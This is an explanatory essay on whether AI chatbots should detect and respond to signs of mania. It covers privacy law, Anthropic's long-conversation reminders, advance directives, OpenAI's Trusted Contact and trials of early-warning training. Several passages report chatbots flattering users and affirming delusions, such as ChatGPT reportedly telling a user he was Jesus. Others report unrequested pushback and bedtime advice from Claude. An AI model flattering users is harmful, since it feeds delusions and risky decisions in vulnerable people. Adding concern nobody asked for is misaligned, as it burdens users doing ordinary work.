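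Defenders of detection can answer that Fricker's injustice depends on a prejudiced judgement, and that doubting someone in the middle of a manic episode need not be prejudiced, because that person really is less reliable about whether they are ill. The chatbot could doubt the user's claim to be well and still believe the complaint about the landlord. A private remark also does less social damage than a rumour at work, and treating mania as too shameful to mention is itself stigmatising. This is a good answer when there is strong evidence of mania, but one enthusiastic message gives the chatbot little reason to doubt the user.

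### Privacy and inferred health data

If a user writes "I've slept three hours and I'm quitting tomorrow" and software marks the account as "possible mania", it creates a health record that the user never supplied and may not know about. A hacker could steal that record, a court could order its release, or the company could later find another use for it. People with bipolar disorder might stop telling chatbots how they sleep, which would hide one of the most useful warning signs.

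European law strictly limits this kind of inference. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats personal data that reveal a person's mental health status as health data, and prohibits companies from processing them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition also covers data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly, in that case a declaration of interests that named a person's partner and so let readers infer sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A stored flag for mania would therefore probably count as health data even if the user was well.

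The GDPR also has an exception for protecting someone's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. Many people with mania, and nearly everyone with hypomania, would not meet that condition. How the rules apply is less clear when a chatbot mentions a user's lack of sleep in one reply and stores no separate judgement, since any chatbot has to process a message to answer it.

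Protection in the United States is less consistent. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them, but usually not a chatbot company dealing directly with consumers. Some states have broader laws, such as Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023, which expressly includes health information that a company infers from other data, including with algorithms. Companies covered by that law generally need consent to collect such information, unless it is necessary for a service the consumer has requested.

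The best reply is that companies can detect signs of mania or grandiosity without keeping a record. They could run the check during the conversation, show any concern only to the user and then discard the result. Anthropic already scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicide or self-harm, and shows a banner with sources of help when it finds them. Discarding results would reduce the risk of leaks and later misuse, but companies might still need users' consent under the GDPR, and errors would be harder to study. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) supports work on detecting risky conversations and calls for research into the trade-offs between safety, usefulness and privacy.

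### The dispute over Claude's long-conversation reminders

All four arguments came up in some form in a 2025 dispute over instructions that Anthropic inserted into long chats with Claude. Anthropic added a "long conversation reminder" to the end of some user messages because, it said, Claude may forget its instructions as a conversation grows. Some users could see the reminder when they opened the log of Claude's reasoning.

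Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* reproduces several passages from the reminder. Claude was not to begin a reply by calling an idea good or fascinating. It was to evaluate theories critically rather than praise them automatically, and to give honest feedback even when it was unwelcome. The reminder also contained an earlier version of Claude's current instruction on signs of mania and psychosis.

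Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains the full paragraph on mania, which told Claude to share its concerns "without either sugar coating them or being infantilizing", and to watch for escalating detachment "even if the conversation begins with seemingly harmless thinking". The company also included the paragraph in its October 2025 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so those models had the instruction from the first message. An earlier set of prompts, for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, didn't mention mania.

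The reminder told Claude to raise a concern only if it noticed signs of illness, and it didn't describe a long conversation as one. Fitzgerald argues that users still took it as an accusation. He says they saw Claude turn from a collaborator into a critic, felt judged and watched, and began to doubt their own thinking. He adds that the reminder appeared regardless of the topic, including in a conversation about the reminder itself.

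He offers little evidence. He quotes one unnamed user, who complained that long chats kept turning into discussions of how annoying the reminders were, and gives no figures for how many people felt accused of being ill. Claude also received several instructions at the same time, so a user who found it colder couldn't easily tell whether it suspected mania or had just stopped giving compliments.

Fitzgerald's main remedy was to make safety measures invisible, though he also wanted users to be able to consent to changes in Claude's behaviour or opt out of them. Hiding the measures might spare people's feelings, but it would worsen the privacy problem, because users can't object to a check they don't know about. Mowshowitz thought that inserting instructions mid-conversation damaged trust, and preferred that Anthropic use separate software if it had to look for problems at all, but conceded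 that its staff might know of dangers that outsiders couldn't see.

On 19 November 2025, Anthropic softened the paragraph in the system prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It dropped the lines about sugar coating and seemingly harmless thinking, and added that reasonable disagreement with Claude should not count as detachment from reality. It kept the core instruction to avoid reinforcing the beliefs and share concerns openly. Anthropic's prompts don't include a reason for the revision, so it is unclear whether the complaints caused it.

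*Protecting well being of users* reports that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, that testers found this "can sometimes feel excessive to the user", and that Anthropic reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. Anthropic then had its models continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. The test wasn't about mania, and Anthropic ran it without the system prompt, but it suggests that making a chatbot more agreeable can make it less likely to correct course.

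Users continued to complain about unrequested concern. In May 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* that hundreds of people on Reddit had described Claude telling them to go to bed, and that even Anthropic didn't seem to fully understand why. Such advice makes sense for someone who has been awake for two nights, but users who hear it for no apparent reason may learn to ignore it.

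Anthropic still uses the long-conversation reminder. Its November 2026 prompt for Opus 5 lists the reminder and explains its purpose but doesn't include the text. Willison found that Anthropic also leaves other important instructions out of its published prompts (*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). Users therefore can't tell from those prompts whether the reminder still mentions mania.

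## Two middle views: the same safe conduct for everyone, or monitoring by consent

Some people accept that a chatbot can harm a manic user but don't want it guessing which users are manic. One option is to make the chatbot safe for everybody, so that it matters less who is ill. Another is to let people who know they have bipolar disorder decide in advance what the chatbot should watch for and how it should respond.

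### The same conduct for everyone

On the uniform-conduct view, a chatbot should not flatter any user, inflate the importance of their ideas or confirm claims they haven't supported. It should tell a user with a new theory of gravity what the theory predicts, where it conflicts with known results and how to test it, whether that user is a physicist, a bored student or a man who hasn't slept for days. Because the same rule keeps the chatbot from flattering someone who is manic, the company doesn't need to infer anyone's health or single out any user.

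Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* comes close to this view, because it recommends two rules that don't depend on who the user is. Its four authors ran tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots and analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from them. They found that chatbots "readily make grandiose claims about users". They recommend that policymakers ensure chatbots aren't excessively sycophantic, because supporting everything a user says encourages delusional thinking. They also want chatbots to state clearly that they aren't sentient, since most of the people studied who had delusional spirals believed otherwise.

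The findings can't show how often flattery harms manic users, because all 19 people had reported harm and the findings concern delusions more than mania. But the case for the rule doesn't depend on a precise figure, because few people lose much when a chatbot stops exaggerating their talents.

The Stanford group also recommends that chatbots transfer users in crisis to appropriate resources, so its approach still requires chatbots that can recognise a crisis.

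One reason to treat everyone the same way is that text is a poor guide to a person's mental state. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two people can write similar things while one is agitated and the other settled. With the same rule for both, a chatbot doesn't have to tell them apart. The rule is also fairly easy to test, because an outside evaluator can send a model the same inflated claim with and without hints of mania and check that the model withholds unearned praise both times.

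Uniform conduct would also protect people whom nobody had reason to worry about. Allan Brooks had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025), and he got out of his delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. If ChatGPT had assessed his ideas soberly on the first day, it might have spared him what followed without mentioning his mental health.

The main obstacle to uniform conduct is commercial. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation into a 2025 version of ChatGPT. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had raised concerns about that version, but was overruled when tests comparing versions showed that users kept coming back. A company that adopts uniform conduct gives up some of that appeal with every user, whereas detection would let it go on flattering everyone it believed to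 be well.

### An accurate answer to a ruinous request

Suppose a woman has slept two hours a night for four nights and is moving to Lisbon on Friday to open a restaurant. She asks a chatbot how to withdraw her whole pension, how much notice she must give on her flat and where to buy a second-hand pizza oven. She claims no special powers and expresses no false beliefs. The chatbot could follow the rule fully by answering all three questions accurately and without praise, and still help her lose her home and savings.

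This gap may be especially important in mania. In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard suggests that if chatbots induce mania, reinforcing false beliefs is probably not the main way they do it. He proposes that they could also boost elated mood and self-esteem, keep pace with racing thoughts and talkativeness, fuel hypersexuality, and deprive people of sleep. A ban on flattery would address the first of these four mechanisms, but a sober, truthful chatbot that answers within seconds at 4 a.m. still keeps pace with the user and keeps them awake. Morrin and colleagues warn that people can deteriorate through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from others, even if no single reply is overtly unsafe.

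Supporters can widen the rule to cover some of this. In 2023, Microsoft temporarily capped the length of all Bing chatbot sessions after a widely reported conversation in which the chatbot behaved erratically. A chatbot could also respond to the size and permanence of a decision, whatever the user's mood. It would tell anyone who asked about cashing in a pension what it costs, whether they can reverse it and why it might be worth waiting a few days.

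The woman would then get only a mild warning. Most people who ask about withdrawing a pension have probably thought about it for months, and a warning forceful enough to stop her would be insufferable to them. The obvious remedy is to say more to her because she has mentioned four nights of almost no sleep. A supporter could correctly reply that the chatbot would say the same to anyone who mentioned this, but OpenAI could say that of its Iceland example too. Once the chatbot says more because of her lack of sleep, it is responding to a sign of mania, and the uniform-conduct view has become a cautious version of the view that chatbots should notice and speak up.

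### Telling the chatbot in advance

If the woman had been through an episode before, she could have written instructions for the chatbot in a calm month: "If I sleep under five hours for three nights and start planning to move abroad, remind me what happened last time. Don't help me move money. Tell me to ring my sister." The chatbot would still have to recognise the signs, but she would have chosen them and given it permission to raise them. Flags are also much more likely to be right for people who have disclosed a diagnosis than for users in general.

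People who know their own history can recognize warning signs that would mean little in a stranger. A case presentation on the blog of the medical publisher JMIR describes a man with bipolar II disorder who ranked his early warning signs as part of his treatment. The earliest reliable ones were reduced sleep and the feeling that "I've never thought this clearly". Many healthy people write something similar after a productive morning. The writer Katie Parrott, who has bipolar disorder, describes a different sign in *Is This Mania, What I Have, Or Is This Superintelligence?*, where she recalls waking at 3 a.m. to flood her company's messaging system.

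*Delusions by design?* proposes something similar for people with psychotic disorders: personalised instructions for the chatbot, regular check-ins, "digital advance statements" and safeguards for escalating a concern. These proposals aren't specific to mania, though a plan based on a person's own warning signs suits an illness that comes in episodes. Trials of self-monitoring have examined whether acting on those signs prevents episodes.

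Telling a chatbot about a diagnosis may achieve nothing by itself. Brinsa's *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* describes a California lawsuit alleging that a man told ChatGPT about his bipolar disorder and his fear of being delusional, and that it later affirmed he was Jesus. A plan made by consent needs the user to give a specific instruction and the chatbot to follow it reliably weeks later.

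### Advance directives and Ulysses contracts

Psychiatry already has documents of this kind, called psychiatric advance directives, in which a person who is well records how they want to be treated if they later become too ill to decide. They might name a drug that worked, a hospital they want to avoid or a relative doctors should call.

A self-binding directive goes further. Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, describe it as a type of advance directive in which people consent to involuntary admission and treatment during a future crisis. If they refuse treatment when the crisis comes, clinicians are to follow the directive instead. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

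The largest study of whether people with bipolar disorder want such directives is *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021). It used a 2017 survey that the charity Bipolar UK had sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for someone to make a statement asking others to follow their care plan during an episode, even if the person objects to it by then. Of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) said definitely or probably yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no.

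King's College London, where several of the researchers work, has reported the figure as 82%. That percentage covers only the 565 people who gave usable reasons for their answer, and undecided people were much less likely to give any.

Among the supporters who gave reasons, 89% said that their thinking, or that of people with the illness, becomes distorted during an episode. Of everyone who gave reasons, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been detained. One supporter, who had given staff permission to detain them if needed, wrote that this "gives back the power to me".

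Only 5.6% of the mailing list completed the survey, a figure that includes carers, and people with strong views on care planning were probably the most likely to respond. The survey also covered care plans, not software, and someone who would trust a psychiatrist to override them might not want a technology company to monitor their sleep.

### When the later self refuses

One objection is that someone in an episode is still a person and may sincerely want something else. In Gergel and colleagues' study, 65 of those who gave reasons rejected self-binding directives, and 40% of them said their thinking during an episode could still be valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Another described mania as a happy, productive time that moved their life forward, and feared that a psychiatrist would press them to sign it away. Others raised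 practical problems, such as plans becoming outdated.

Most respondents, whether for or against, seemed to assume that a directive would apply only after a person had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. But a chatbot would ideally act at the first signs, when the user can still take in a warning and may also be perfectly capable of changing their mind.

How much this matters depends on what the chatbot does. Repeating the user's own words about the last episode doesn't override anyone, so the chatbot can do it early and on little evidence. Refusing to help with a bank transfer blocks something the user wants now, so it should require several of the agreed signs. Messaging the user's sister is harder to undo, because she can't forget what she has read.

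A chatbot can't force users to keep to a directive they agreed to earlier, because they can delete it, open a second account or switch to a competitor. This makes a chatbot directive much less threatening than one that authorises detention in hospital, but also much weaker, especially for someone determined to go ahead with an urgent plan.

### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

The nearest thing to such a plan in a major chatbot is Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out in ChatGPT on 7 May 2026. OpenAI built it for self-harm, not mania. It works as follows, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*:

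1. An adult with a personal account nominates one other adult in the settings. Work and university accounts don't have the feature.
2. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept. Nothing is active until they do.
3. Automated systems look for signs that the user may be talking about self-harm or suicide in a way that indicates a serious safety concern.
4. If they find any, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
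5. A small team of trained people reviews the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It explains that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in. It includes no chat details or transcripts.

The user therefore learns of a possible alert before any reviewer sees the conversation, and can reach the contact first. The user can also remove the contact at any time, but the contact then receives a brief notice of the removal, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. This notice could be valuable in mania, because a sister who learned one night that she had been removed might well call, even though the notice doesn't mention illness.

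Few people may know that Trusted Contact exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee asked her editor and several other users, and ChatGPT had never told any of them about it. A colleague then set up a new account, and the app never mentioned the feature. When Chatterjee asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app and corrected itself only when she insisted.

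OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR's check was small and informal, but it shows that a new user can easily miss the feature.

Waiting until a user is in distress to suggest a contact would be worse in mania. A suicidal person may welcome the suggestion, but someone who feels magnificent has little reason to enrol. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. In focus groups, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or attempts told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside that they wanted to set up a contact while they were thinking clearly.

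### What a version for mania would need

The trigger would have to be different from one for suicide risk, because a single message can reveal a suicidal plan, while mania usually shows as a change over several days. The user could list the signs in advance, including some that software can check without judging anyone's mood, such as messages sent between 2 and 5 a.m. on three nights running. Even this rule would give a false alarm if the user had travelled to another time zone or started a night shift, so the chatbot should first ask the user about the change.

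The plan would also need stages. At the first sign, the chatbot could show the user the note they wrote when well. If the signs continued, it could stop helping with the risky actions they had listed, such as making large transfers or writing a resignation letter, and remind them that they had asked for this. It would notify the contact only in the last stage, after warning the user. People could choose to have only the first stage, which doesn't require naming a contact or sharing private information with anyone.

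Human review would be harder for mania than for a suicide alert, which a reviewer may be able to confirm by reading one conversation. To confirm a change in someone's sleep, speech and plans, a reviewer might have to read a week or more of private messages and compare them with an ordinary week. OpenAI may not have enough staff for this. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. A plan could avoid most of this reading by relying on simple rules set by the user, but would cause more false alarms. Mania usually allows more time than a suicidal crisis, so a review within a day might be enough unless the user was about to do something urgent, such as board a plane.

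An alert that uses the word "mania" could reveal a diagnosis the contact didn't know about. The user could avoid this by writing the alert in advance, perhaps as "I asked ChatGPT to tell you if I stopped sleeping. Please call me."

The contact would need different advice, too. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* recommends phrases such as "That sounds really hard" and explains how to ask about suicide. Someone who is elated may reply that life has never been better. The contact would do better to ask about sleep, medication and money, and to know in advance which doctor to ring. OpenAI also advises contacts to respect a refusal to talk if they believe the person can stay safe. A refusal is quite likely in mania, so the two people should agree beforehand how the contact will respond.

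Users would also need protection from a bad choice of contact. One person in Gergel and colleagues' study rejected self-binding because their family was "very controlling". An alert about mania could give such a family a reason to dismiss whatever the user said next. Users should therefore be able to see every alert and change their contact easily while they are well.

If the plan is easy to change, the user may try to cancel everything during an episode. A delay of, say, three days before cancellation took effect would help, because the chatbot could keep reminding the user of the plan and the user would have time to reconsider. In Europe, this could conflict with the GDPR, which lets people withdraw their consent to data processing at any time. A company might have to stop monitoring at once, and could then do little more than tell the contact that the plan had ended, if the user had agreed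 to that.

Research on self-binding directives offers some guidance on setting up such a plan. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the reasons given for and against these directives in 50 articles. King's College London's account of that work calls for pilot projects with informed consent, an assessment of capacity, help with drafting, independent review and secure storage that people can reach in a crisis. A settings menu provides almost none of this. A doctor or a bipolar charity could help someone write the plan after an episode, while the signs are fresh, and review it each year to keep it current.

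Even a well-designed plan would miss everyone who doesn't know they need one. The psychiatrist John Torous told TIME, in an article about psychosis, that "people may not know they have this kind of risk". Many people in a first manic episode, like the man in the British case, have no diagnosis or earlier signs to report. Before his episode, a chatbot could have given him only the protection it offered everyone.

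## Does catching mania early help people?

Anyone who wants a chatbot to speak up about mania is assuming that catching it early helps people. There is fairly good evidence that it does for people who already know they have bipolar disorder, provided a clinic can treat them quickly. Apps that monitor mood have helped much less, and treating people before a first episode has had mixed results.

### What comes before an episode

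Early warning signs are changes in sleep, speech, energy or behaviour that come before a full episode. *Initial and relapse prodromes in adult patients with episodes of bipolar disorder* (Andrade-González, Álvarez-Cadenas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 22 studies of these signs in 1,809 adults with the disorder. Several of the signs that patients most often reported before a relapse came only before mania or hypomania: talking more than usual, having more energy and doing more, racing thoughts, higher self-esteem, a strong interest in sex, and overspending. Most of these are milder forms of the symptoms of mania.

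Short sleep isn't on that list, although it is one of the best-known signs of mania. One study in the review found that when patients slept less, they shifted into mania or hypomania the next day. Another found that shorter sleep predicted more severe depression over six months. A user who mentions three bad nights could therefore be heading toward mania or depression, and a chatbot would need to know whether they felt exhausted or full of energy.

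The signs before a first episode are much less specific. In one study, 30 patients remembered that before age 16 they were easily bored, fidgety, hard on themselves and prone to worry. They scored higher on these traits than healthy adults did, but many teenagers who never become manic have the same traits.

All 22 studies started with people who had bipolar disorder, so they can show how often overspending comes before mania, but not how often other people overspend without becoming manic. Developers of a chatbot for the general public need both figures.

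The signs also vary from person to person. In one of the studies, more than 70% of patients named signs of their own, such as "increased sensitivity to racism". In another, patients and relatives mentioned loud music, greater religiosity and finding decisions easy. Patients and relatives also tend to notice different signs. In a study that asked both groups about mania, 35% of patients but only 18% of relatives mentioned changes in thinking, such as poor concentration, while 22% of patients and 47% of relatives mentioned changes in behaviour, such as talking more. A user may tell a chatbot about racing thoughts, but it won't see behaviour that relatives might notice, such as interrupting people at dinner.

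Some clinicians look for even smaller changes to gain time. For *Ultra-Early Warning Signs of Mania in Participants of Bipolar Disorder Psychoeducation Groups* (2026), Barilla’, Venco and colleagues asked 25 patients in Mantua, Italy, for the first small change they notice before becoming "too high". The patients named 73. The most common were taking more care over their appearance, waking slightly earlier, exercising more, posting more on social media and driving faster. Patients under 40 mentioned music or digital media about twice as often as those aged 60 or over.

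The Mantua patients had all had at least two episodes and were attending groups that teach people to spot such signs. The researchers relied on the patients' memories and didn't follow them to see whether the signs predicted another episode. In someone without that history, the same changes, such as getting up early, going for a run and buying a new jacket, mean very little and are usually just part of a good week.

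### How much warning there is

In most studies that measured how long the early signs of a manic or hypomanic relapse lasted, the average was between a week and a month. One study found longer averages of about four and a half weeks for patients whose latest episode hadn't involved psychosis and seven weeks for those whose latest episode had.

Patients can't use all of that time, because they often lose insight before the episode peaks. Morriss (2004), in *The early warning symptom intervention for patients with bipolar affective disorder*, estimates that patients usually have two to four weeks between first noticing the signs and losing insight, after which they are unwilling or unable to seek treatment. Some have only a few days. Carers take about a week longer than patients to notice, partly because they can't see what the patient is feeling.

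There is no useful figure for how long a first episode of mania or hypomania takes to build up. Two studies in Andrade-González and colleagues' review found averages of six weeks and around three years. The studies probably measured different things, and patients may have struggled to say when a change in mood became the start of an illness.

### Teaching people their own signs

Each sign is too common to act on alone, so Morriss's method identifies a set of signs for each patient. The patient recalls two past manic episodes and writes each early sign on a card. They put the cards in the order the signs appeared, and add a card marked "insight" at the point where they stopped recognising that they were ill. Only signs that came before that point in both episodes can go into the plan.

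The patient also keeps a mood diary for at least a week while well, and stops counting any sign of mania that appears in it as a warning. This prevents some false alarms. For example, someone who often stays up late when well learns not to take a late night as a sign of mania.

The final set contains four to six signs. When two or three of the earliest appear, the patient starts checking for the others every day and takes some simple precautions. When the later ones appear, the patient contacts a professional who is named in the agreed plan and already knows what it says.

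*Randomised controlled trial of efficacy of teaching patients with bipolar disorder* (Perry, Tarrier and colleagues, 1999) tested this approach on 69 patients in four British health trusts. All had relapsed in the previous 12 months. One group had routine care plus 7 to 12 sessions with a research psychologist, and the other had routine care alone.

A quarter of the patients in routine care had a manic relapse within 17 weeks, while it took 65 weeks for a quarter of the trained patients to have one. Over 18 months, the trained patients also had about 30% fewer manic relapses, although with so few patients the true reduction could have been anywhere from 8% to 52%. They did better socially and at work too.

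The training had no effect on depression. *Enhanced relapse prevention for bipolar disorder – ERP trial* (Lobban, Gamble and colleagues, 2007) suggests this was because the early signs of depression are harder to identify, people have fewer clear ways to cope with them, and antidepressants take time to work. If so, mania is a better target for early action than depression.

Perry and colleagues taught patients both to recognise the signs of mania and to get treatment promptly. Their result therefore doesn't show that recognition, the only part a chatbot could provide, helps by itself.

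Other trials broadly supported the approach. Cochrane's *Interventions for helping people recognise early signs of recurrence in bipolar disorder* (2007) found 11 randomised trials (1,324 patients in total, according to Lobban, Gamble and colleagues). Only six provided data on the main outcome, the time until a new episode. In those six, patients who had learned to spot early signs relapsed at a little over half the rate of the others at any given time (hazard ratio 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.82). They were also less likely to go into hospital.

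The five trials without data on relapse may have had less favourable results. Many of the patients also received other psychological help, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from learning to recognise warning signs. *Interventions for helping people recognise early signs of recurrence in bipolar disorder* (Gupta, Astill Wright and colleagues, 2025) is a plan for a new Cochrane review that should help answer this, because it will include comparisons with psychological treatment that does not cover warning signs.

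The early results may also be better than ordinary practice would produce, because of the patients chosen. *Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy for Severe and Recurrent Bipolar Disorders* points out that several trials, including Perry's, recruited mostly people who were well at the time and had few other psychiatric problems.

In *Enhanced relapse prevention for bipolar disorder by community mental health teams* (2010), Lobban, Taylor and colleagues tested the approach under more ordinary conditions, with 23 teams and 96 patients. Staff on some teams received 12 hours of training and then taught their own patients, while the other teams provided their usual care. The researchers assigned whole teams rather than individual patients because a plan works only if whoever answers the phone knows about it.

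The median time to the next episode was 8.5 weeks longer for patients of the trained teams, and their everyday functioning improved. But the hazard ratio was 0.79 (confidence interval 0.45 to 1.38), so the training could have more than halved the relapse rate or increased it somewhat. The trial was too small to settle whether the training reduces relapse, and the researchers had designed it mainly to test whether a large trial was feasible.

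### The same lessons on a website

The relapse-prevention trial that most resembles chatbot use tested a website, ERPonline, that delivered the course without a clinician. In *Assessing Feasibility and Acceptability of Web-Based Enhanced Relapse Prevention for Bipolar Disorder*, Lobban, Dodd and colleagues (2017) gave 47 people with bipolar disorder access to the website and put another 49 on a waiting list. Both groups continued their usual treatment.

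Over 48 weeks, people with access to the site checked themselves for signs of hypomania more often than those on the waiting list. The trial found no evidence that this reduced relapses or symptoms. However, only about 15% of participants relapsed, so a trial of this size could easily have missed a real benefit.

Many people also skipped the most relevant modules. At least half of those with access never opened the one on the early signs of high mood, and at least half never opened the one on coping with it. The researchers recommend considering human support for future users. A chatbot could avoid some of this problem, because it can raise the subject in a conversation the user is already having. But the people in this trial did pay more attention to their warning signs, and this made no visible difference to their health.

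### Monitoring by smartphone

A phone app can monitor someone every day, which few clinics could manage. Andrade-González and colleagues suggest an app that checks for the most common warning signs, and a research group in Copenhagen has tested related systems in four randomised trials. Patients record details such as their mood, sleep and activity on a smartphone each day, and in most versions clinicians can see the entries and respond.

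The group's first trial, MONARCA I, compared this monitoring with standard care (described in *Scoping review on the identification and evaluation of available digital applications*, 2025). MONARCA II repeated the comparison with a newer system (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2019, *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder*). RADMIS recruited people discharged from hospital (Faurholt-Jepsen, Tønning and colleagues, 2021, *Reducing the rate of psychiatric Re-ADMISsions in Bipolar Disorder using smartphones*). The most recently reported trial, SmartBipolar, examined whether feedback from clinicians adds anything (Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues, 2026, *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback*).

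| Trial | Patients and length | Main result | Findings on mania |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I | 78, six months | No significant reduction in symptoms | Fewer manic symptoms in some subgroups |
| MONARCA II | 129, nine months | No significant effect on manic or depressive symptoms | Fewer manic episodes but more depressive ones in secondary analyses |
| RADMIS | 98, six months | No fewer or shorter readmissions | Slightly higher mania scores with monitoring |
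| SmartBipolar | 201, six months | No difference in how unstable patients' moods were | No difference in manic symptoms |

The findings on mania conflict, so they may be due to chance. The increase in RADMIS was about two points on a scale that runs to 60, and was of borderline statistical significance. The signs of longer or more frequent depression in both MONARCA trials are a little more worrying, because Morriss has also noticed that some patients who monitor their symptoms dwell on how depressed they are. But RADMIS found no such effect on depression, and patients in both RADMIS and MONARCA II reported less stress with monitoring.

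SmartBipolar is harder to interpret than the other three trials because all its patients monitored themselves. One group did only that, a second also got exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, and a third got both the exercises and feedback from clinicians. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that adding the exercises or feedback helped, but it can't show whether monitoring itself helped.

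Several of the Copenhagen researchers had helped to develop the MONARCA system, which makes their negative results more convincing. One likely problem is that the system relies heavily on patients' own ratings, which are poor at picking up mania. A chatbot might do better if it could recognise signs in a user's messages that the user hadn't noticed, though that depends on how clearly mania shows in what people write.

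Other researchers have tried to avoid self-report by using data that phones collect automatically. *Toward clinical digital phenotyping* (Huckvale, Venkatesh and Christensen, 2019) describes attempts to predict manic and depressive states from people's movements, calls, typing and voices. At the time, such studies typically followed a few tens of people for a short period. The review also notes that people with bipolar disorder often can't get timely treatment even when subtle symptoms appear up to four weeks before a relapse, a problem that better prediction wouldn't solve.

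### Before a first episode

People in a first episode of mania have no earlier episodes to learn from. The closest evidence on catching a first episode early comes from studies of people who seem likely to develop bipolar disorder, and it shows that these people are hard to identify.

*Improving early recognition and intervention in people at increased risk* (Pfennig, Leopold and colleagues, 2020) describes Early-BipoLife, a German study of 1,419 people aged 15 to 35. Most had depression, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or another possible risk factor, such as a relative with bipolar disorder. Each full assessment took trained staff three to seven hours. *Functional Outcome Prediction in Young Adults With Mental Health Symptoms* reports that 31 of the 918 people who completed two years of follow-up, or about 3%, developed bipolar disorder.

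Narrower criteria pick out people at higher risk. *Clinical Risk Constellations for the Development of Bipolar Disorders* reports studies in which 14% to 23% of young people who met such criteria went on to develop mania, hypomania or bipolar disorder, mostly within one or two years. Some of the rest may have become ill later, and treatment may have protected others, since everyone in Early-BipoLife received counselling and treatment. But if experts can't reliably predict a first episode after hours of interviews, a chatbot is unlikely to do so from a few weeks of messages, though it has a better chance of noticing an episode that has already begun.

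Early-BipoLife observed people without testing any particular treatment, but an earlier German trial, EarlyCBT, tested group therapy. Pfennig, Leopold and colleagues (2014) describe the design in *Early specific cognitive-behavioural psychotherapy in subjects at high risk for bipolar disorders*. Participants were aged 15 to 30, had a family history of mood disorders, already had some symptoms and were coping less well than the year before. For 14 weeks, some attended therapy that covered stress, problem solving and early warning signs. The others attended unstructured meetings of the same length, in which the therapists tried to avoid doing anything therapeutic.

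*The Management of Prodromal Symptoms of Bipolar Disorder* reports that depressive symptoms improved in both groups of participants, and that the groups did not differ in depression or in early symptoms of bipolar disorder. Company and attention may have helped everyone. People also tend to join a trial when they feel especially bad, so many would have improved anyway.

The wider evidence is a little more encouraging. *Early intervention for people at high risk of developing bipolar disorder*, a review of 16 studies with 755 people, found that psychological treatments improved various outcomes and found preliminary support for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, in reducing mood symptoms. But Pfennig and colleagues report in their account of Early-BipoLife that trials of the mood stabilisers lithium and divalproex were too small and didn't show that the drugs worked in people at risk. None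 of this evidence proves that treatment can prevent a first manic episode.

The better argument for reaching people early is that many wait years for the right diagnosis. The same account puts the average delay at up to ten years, and links late treatment to worse functioning, a higher risk of suicide and a weaker response to mood stabilisers. These links don't prove that the delay caused these outcomes, because people who wait longer may, for example, have milder highs that are easy to miss or less access to doctors. Still, it is reasonable to think that some of them would have done better with earlier treatment.

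### From trained patients to strangers

Undiagnosed chatbot users lack almost everything that made early action possible for patients in the relapse-prevention trials. Those patients knew they had bipolar disorder, agreed to take part, and had usually had an episode in the past year or two. They also learned their warning signs while well. Lobban and colleagues ran one trial with community teams and another with a website, and both excluded anyone who had been in an episode during the previous four weeks. Morriss considers people who are already manic or hypomanic unsuitable for the training.

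Morriss warns that even people who have recently been diagnosed may not accept that they are at high risk of relapse. If some people doubt this when a psychiatrist tells them, someone without a diagnosis may well doubt a similar warning from a chatbot.

People developing mania often go through a period when they are changing but can still listen. This finding probably does apply to strangers, since a first episode may well build up in a similar way, though over an uncertain length of time. This supports speaking up at the first good evidence instead of waiting for certainty.

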